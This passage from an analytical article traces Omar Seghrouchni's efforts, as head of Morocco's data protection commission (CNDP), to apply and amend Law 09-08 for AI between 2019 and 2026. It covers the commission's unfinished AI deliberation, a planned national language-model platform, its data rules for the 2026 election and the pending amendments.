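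The request also depends on enforcement in Morocco, because the GDPR requires the European Commission to consider whether a country has an independent, effective authority with adequate enforcement powers. Seghrouchni expected the revision of Law 09-08 to bring Morocco closer to the European standard. Until it passes, the request relies on existing penalties, which he has said do not deter violations.

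## Applying the data law to AI and rewriting it, 2019 to 2026

A year after his appointment, Seghrouchni had a draft law to replace Law 09-08. He presented it to the Children's Parliament in Marrakech on 21 November 2019, in an extraordinary session during a national congress on children's rights. According to MAP, he explained the rights of data subjects, the duties of data controllers, and the rules for social networks and cloud services. He also spoke of tools to protect citizens from false information, manipulation and errors of reasoning, which go well beyond the usual scope of a data protection law. The children questioned him, made recommendations and approved the draft by a majority in a simulated vote.

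There is no record of any other vote on the draft, and no published text of it has been found. AI was not among the themes MAP listed.

When Lettre d'Artemis asked him in early 2025 whether it was time to update the law, Seghrouchni said that the CNDP had been working on it for months, even years. He said that a law is only as important as the maturity of the population it addresses, and that the CNDP was trying to raise this maturity so that people would accept and apply the new text. This may be a reason to delay heavier duties for small firms, but it hardly explains the wait for the social network rules, which were already in the 2019 draft and would bind a few very large companies.

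### The case for applying Law 09-08 to AI

In the same interview, Seghrouchni argued that Morocco already had a law for much of AI. He reasoned that Law 09-08 governs the processing of personal data, so it applies to any AI system that uses such data. He said it would be "damaging" to treat these systems as anything other than personal data processing.

This part of the argument is convincing, because if AI were exempt, any company could avoid the law by switching to AI software. A company that ranks job applicants with an AI tool is a data controller with the usual duties, just as it would be if a clerk ranked them on a spreadsheet.

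He said that AI complicates how automatic decisions about citizens are "manufactured". The CNDP therefore had to keep the process honest, fair and verifiable, and citizens always had to have human and legal recourse. For a rejected job applicant, this would mean that the company could show what had led to the ranking, and that a person with the power to change the result would consider an objection.

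Seghrouchni cited no article of the law for these requirements, and they are harder to meet than the duty to notify. An inspector can read a scoring rule with ten criteria and check it against a file. A modern AI model calculates its score from millions or billions of numbers that its developer never set by hand, and the developer may be unable to explain a particular result. Seghrouchni accepted that the CNDP, which was already late with ordinary files, had to build the skills to supervise such systems.

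His general principle was that the state should regulate the use of a technology rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to a car that can reach 450 km/h, but whose owner may not drive it past a school at 120 km/h.

States regulate cars as well as driving, which weakens the comparison. A manufacturer cannot sell a car without working brakes. Seghrouchni accepts similar checks on software. He supports "privacy by design", which means building data protection into a system from the start, and he later said that the state needed its information security directorate to inspect the "mechanics" of information systems. His commission's moratorium on facial recognition had also applied regardless of purpose. In practice, he seems to prefer judging each use separately, with exceptions for technologies that the CNDP considers risky enough.

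The argument also leaves out AI risks that do not come from personal data. A chatbot can tell a farmer the wrong pesticide dose, a criminal can use a coding model to write malicious software, and an image generator can produce a photograph of a riot that never happened. These cases do not refute Seghrouchni, who claimed only that the law covers AI when it uses personal data. But even if the CNDP applied Law 09-08 perfectly, it would still have no clear power over some of the most serious harms.

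Law 09-08 is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI models, even when they involve personal data. The law requires a stated purpose, but a chatbot's developer trains it for thousands of uses that nobody listed in advance. The training text may include facts about people who do not know the developer has collected them. If one of them asks for a correction, the developer has no single record to edit, because training spreads what the model has learned across its internal numbers. Many developers are also based abroad, where a Moroccan order is difficult to enforce.

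Some of the reforms Seghrouchni requested in 2025 would help with this. He wanted the law to include deterrent penalties and to specify how Morocco should deal with the largest digital companies and exchange personal data with other countries. He did not say what the rules for these companies should be.

He also wanted better protection for "white hats", people who look for security flaws in computer systems and report them responsibly. Probing a system without its owner's permission can be an offence even if the aim is to help, so a researcher who finds an open database may stay silent and leave the flaw for someone else to exploit. The CNSS leak of April 2025 showed how much damage an unrepaired weakness can do, although it is not known whether anyone had spotted that one beforehand.

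### The unfinished deliberation on AI

On 18 March 2025 the CNDP made the argument its official position, stating in a communiqué that Law 09-08 governs AI processing that uses personal data. It added that such processing needs special attention so that citizens have a remedy against automatic decisions, and named integrity, transparency, fairness and legibility as guiding principles.

The CNDP also announced that it had begun work on a deliberation about AI, without setting a deadline. It was still gathering views, although Yabiladi's headline, *Morocco's CNDP launches deliberation on AI and personal data protection*, could suggest that a decision was already under way. The commission had compared other countries' rules and consulted foreign authorities. It now invited Moroccan and foreign experts, scientific and professional bodies, institutions, civil society associations and anyone else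 who could help clarify the subject to hearings.

A supplement that TelQuel published in April 2026 describes in more detail what the deliberation might require. The main subjects of the work included technical documentation, human oversight, impact assessments and the ability to demonstrate compliance. A company planning an AI project would have to involve its lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start instead of leaving the project to one technical team.

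The deliberation had apparently not appeared by late 2026. In the April supplement Seghrouchni still called it "upcoming", and Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, described it as in preparation. The CNDP website's news list mentions no such decision up to 21 October 2026, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the commission's election rules from that summer.

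The delay affects companies as well as citizens. A bank that wants to score loan applicants with AI knows it must notify the CNDP, but not which documents the commission will expect or how much a human reviewer must be able to change. During the pandemic, the CNDP took sixteen months to move from its facial recognition moratorium to a general rule. By November 2026, its work on AI had lasted twenty months. AI is a much broader subject, but the commission could have issued a short rule on one common use, such as recruitment, while it continued with the rest.

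### The TelQuel interviews and the AI platform

Seghrouchni repeated and extended his argument in two TelQuel supplements. According to a notice in the first, TelQuel Impact's *Comment le Maroc veut bâtir sa confiance numérique* (2025), TelQuel produced it in partnership with the digital ministry and the CNDP, and the magazine's newsroom was not involved. The April 2026 supplement seems to carry no such notice, but it was probably a partnership too, because it has the same TelQuel Impact label and a web address containing the CNDP's name. Both are good evidence of Seghrouchni's positions, since he was speaking for himself, but poor evidence of how well the CNDP works. Neither interviewer pressed him on the missing deliberation.

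In December 2025 Seghrouchni called AI "one kind of processing among others" and warned that rigid overregulation would make Morocco miss opportunities. He argued that strong data protection makes a country more attractive to foreign investors, because they are usually subject to data protection rules at home and need to maintain the same standard abroad. He also pointed citizens to a public register of the declarations and authorisations that the CNDP has processed. A job applicant could use it to check whether an employer had notified the CNDP of its recruitment files, and complain if it had not.

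By April 2026 his attention had moved from automatic decisions, where his earlier account had started, to the data behind them. He told TelQuel that the coming deliberation would cover the personal data used to train AI, as well as human recourse. He did not say whether developers would need people's consent to train on their data, which is probably the most disputed question.

He also warned that Morocco could end up in a "digital shanty town", a disorder of applications built without a plan. His remedy was to choose the right architecture and "urbanise" digital society, vocabulary from his former profession, information-systems architecture. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, then digital minister, had used the same image in the December supplement, and it is unclear which of them used it first.

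Her article explained an agreement that the ministry and the CNDP had signed on 11 September 2025. The two institutions planned a national platform for responsible AI, based on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The platform was meant to take account of Moroccan language, culture and law, and to offer tools to citizens, companies and public offices.

The agreement fits Seghrouchni's belief in dealing with privacy at the design stage, when changes are easier to make, but it fits less well with his account of the CNDP's role. In the same supplement, he distinguished executive institutions such as the ministry from independent ones such as the CNDP, which check the executive institutions' work. If the platform later mishandled what citizens typed into it, the CNDP would have to investigate a system it had helped plan. The CNDP could reduce this problem by limiting itself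 to published advice and leaving design decisions to the ministry, but the supplement does not describe such a division.

In his second post, at the CDAI, Seghrouchni oversees the law on access to information. In December he said that citizens should use this right reasonably, and not as "a Kalashnikov" to fire wrongly at the public sector. He also asked public bodies to listen more and account for themselves, and announced a national portal for information requests that would eventually show live statistics. In April he defined sovereignty as respect for the "private life" of states. But privacy partly protects people against the state, and under the access law, public bodies owe citizens information.

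### Merzouga and the 2026 election

On 19 June 2026 Seghrouchni was in Merzouga, in the south-east, for the end of RallyIA Future Lab, an AI event that the digital ministry organised for more than a thousand young people. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) listed him among the officials at the closing ceremony. He argued there that data protection and faster AI development go together, according to Yao (2026), *Omar Seghrouchni (CNDP) : «Pas de succès pour l’IA sans protection des données»* ("no success for AI without data protection").

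This is doubtful as a general claim, since the largest American AI companies grew up in a country without a general federal data protection law. It is better advice for a Moroccan start-up that hopes to sell in Europe. TelQuel's April supplement mentions one start-up, a maker of AI farm-management software, that credits its compliance with Law 09-08 for the software's use in several EU countries. This is the company's own account, given at the signing of a CNDP agreement, but European customers do have to ask how a supplier handles personal data.

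The CNDP's *Les dix impératifs à respecter durant les opérations et les consultations électorales* (2026), dated 3 August, set out ten personal data rules for the parliamentary election of 23 September 2026. Several restated general duties in Law 09-08, such as notifying the commission in advance. Parties also needed explicit consent to use people's political opinions and prior consent for direct marketing. Other rules covered voters' rights over their data, contracts with suppliers, transfers, and cooperation. The CNDP informed the parties first and then the public, and opened a telephone line for questions, according to Le360's *Morocco’s CNDP issues personal data rules for 2026 election campaign* (2026).

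The consent rule shows Law 09-08 working as Seghrouchni says it should. If a party uses an AI model to guess from its followers' social media posts how each will vote, it is using data about political opinions, and it makes little difference that the analysis is automated.

The fifth rule required parties to label any content made with AI. For this rule, the CNDP cited the penal code and the organic law on the House of Representatives, not Law 09-08. Data protection law may cover a fake video of a candidate, because it uses that person's face and voice, but an invented crowd at a rally need not show anyone real. The commission could remind parties of the labelling rule only by relying on other laws, which is the practical limit of Seghrouchni's argument. No public assessment of whether the parties complied has come to light.

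On 25 February 2026 Seghrouchni signed an agreement in Lisbon with Paula Meira Lourenço, president of the Portuguese data protection authority. The CNDP and the Portuguese authority will exchange expertise and information, with AI and deepfakes among their priorities, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Morocco, Portugal Formalize Data Protection Cooperation Amid AI Surge*.

### The 2026 amendments

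In July 2026 Seghrouchni told Hespress that amendments to Law 09-08 would keep its basic principles and spirit while extending it to new kinds of processing. He named AI, blockchain and precision medicine, and said the aim was to balance innovation with fundamental rights. This sounds more modest than the replacement law he had presented in 2019, but the difference may be partly in wording, since he still spoke of an overhaul in April.

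Keeping the principles may be harder than he suggested, because each technology makes at least one of them difficult to apply. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers copy, designed so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Someone with the right to correct an error in it may therefore find no one able to do it. Precision medicine adapts treatment to a patient's genes, and a genome also reveals information about parents, siblings and children who never agreed to a test. The CNDP had prepared for this subject with a group of genomics experts, who presented their recommendations on 11 May 2026, according to the CNDP's *Protection des Données à caractère personnel et Information Génomique* (2026).

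A separate text may cover AI risks outside data protection. Hespress reported that the new digital minister, Ahmed Rahhou, announced on 10 November 2026 that Morocco had begun preparing a framework for AI and its uses, and that he said a week later that regulating AI would not involve negotiating with global companies or imposing obligations on them. If he keeps to this, the amended data law could be Morocco's main way to hold foreign AI developers to account, and the rules on large platforms that Seghrouchni wanted would matter more.

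The CNDP and the justice ministry had drafted the amendments together. On 22 November, Hespress reported, citing an official source, that the text had gone to the General Secretariat of the Government, which was discussing it with the CNDP. The source would not give further details. The next day, El Khyat (2026), in *Morocco wants to update its data privacy laws for the AI era*, noted that neither the full text nor a final timetable was public. It is therefore not known whether the amendments include the deterrent penalties, the platform rules or the protection for ethical hackers that Seghrouchni had asked for.
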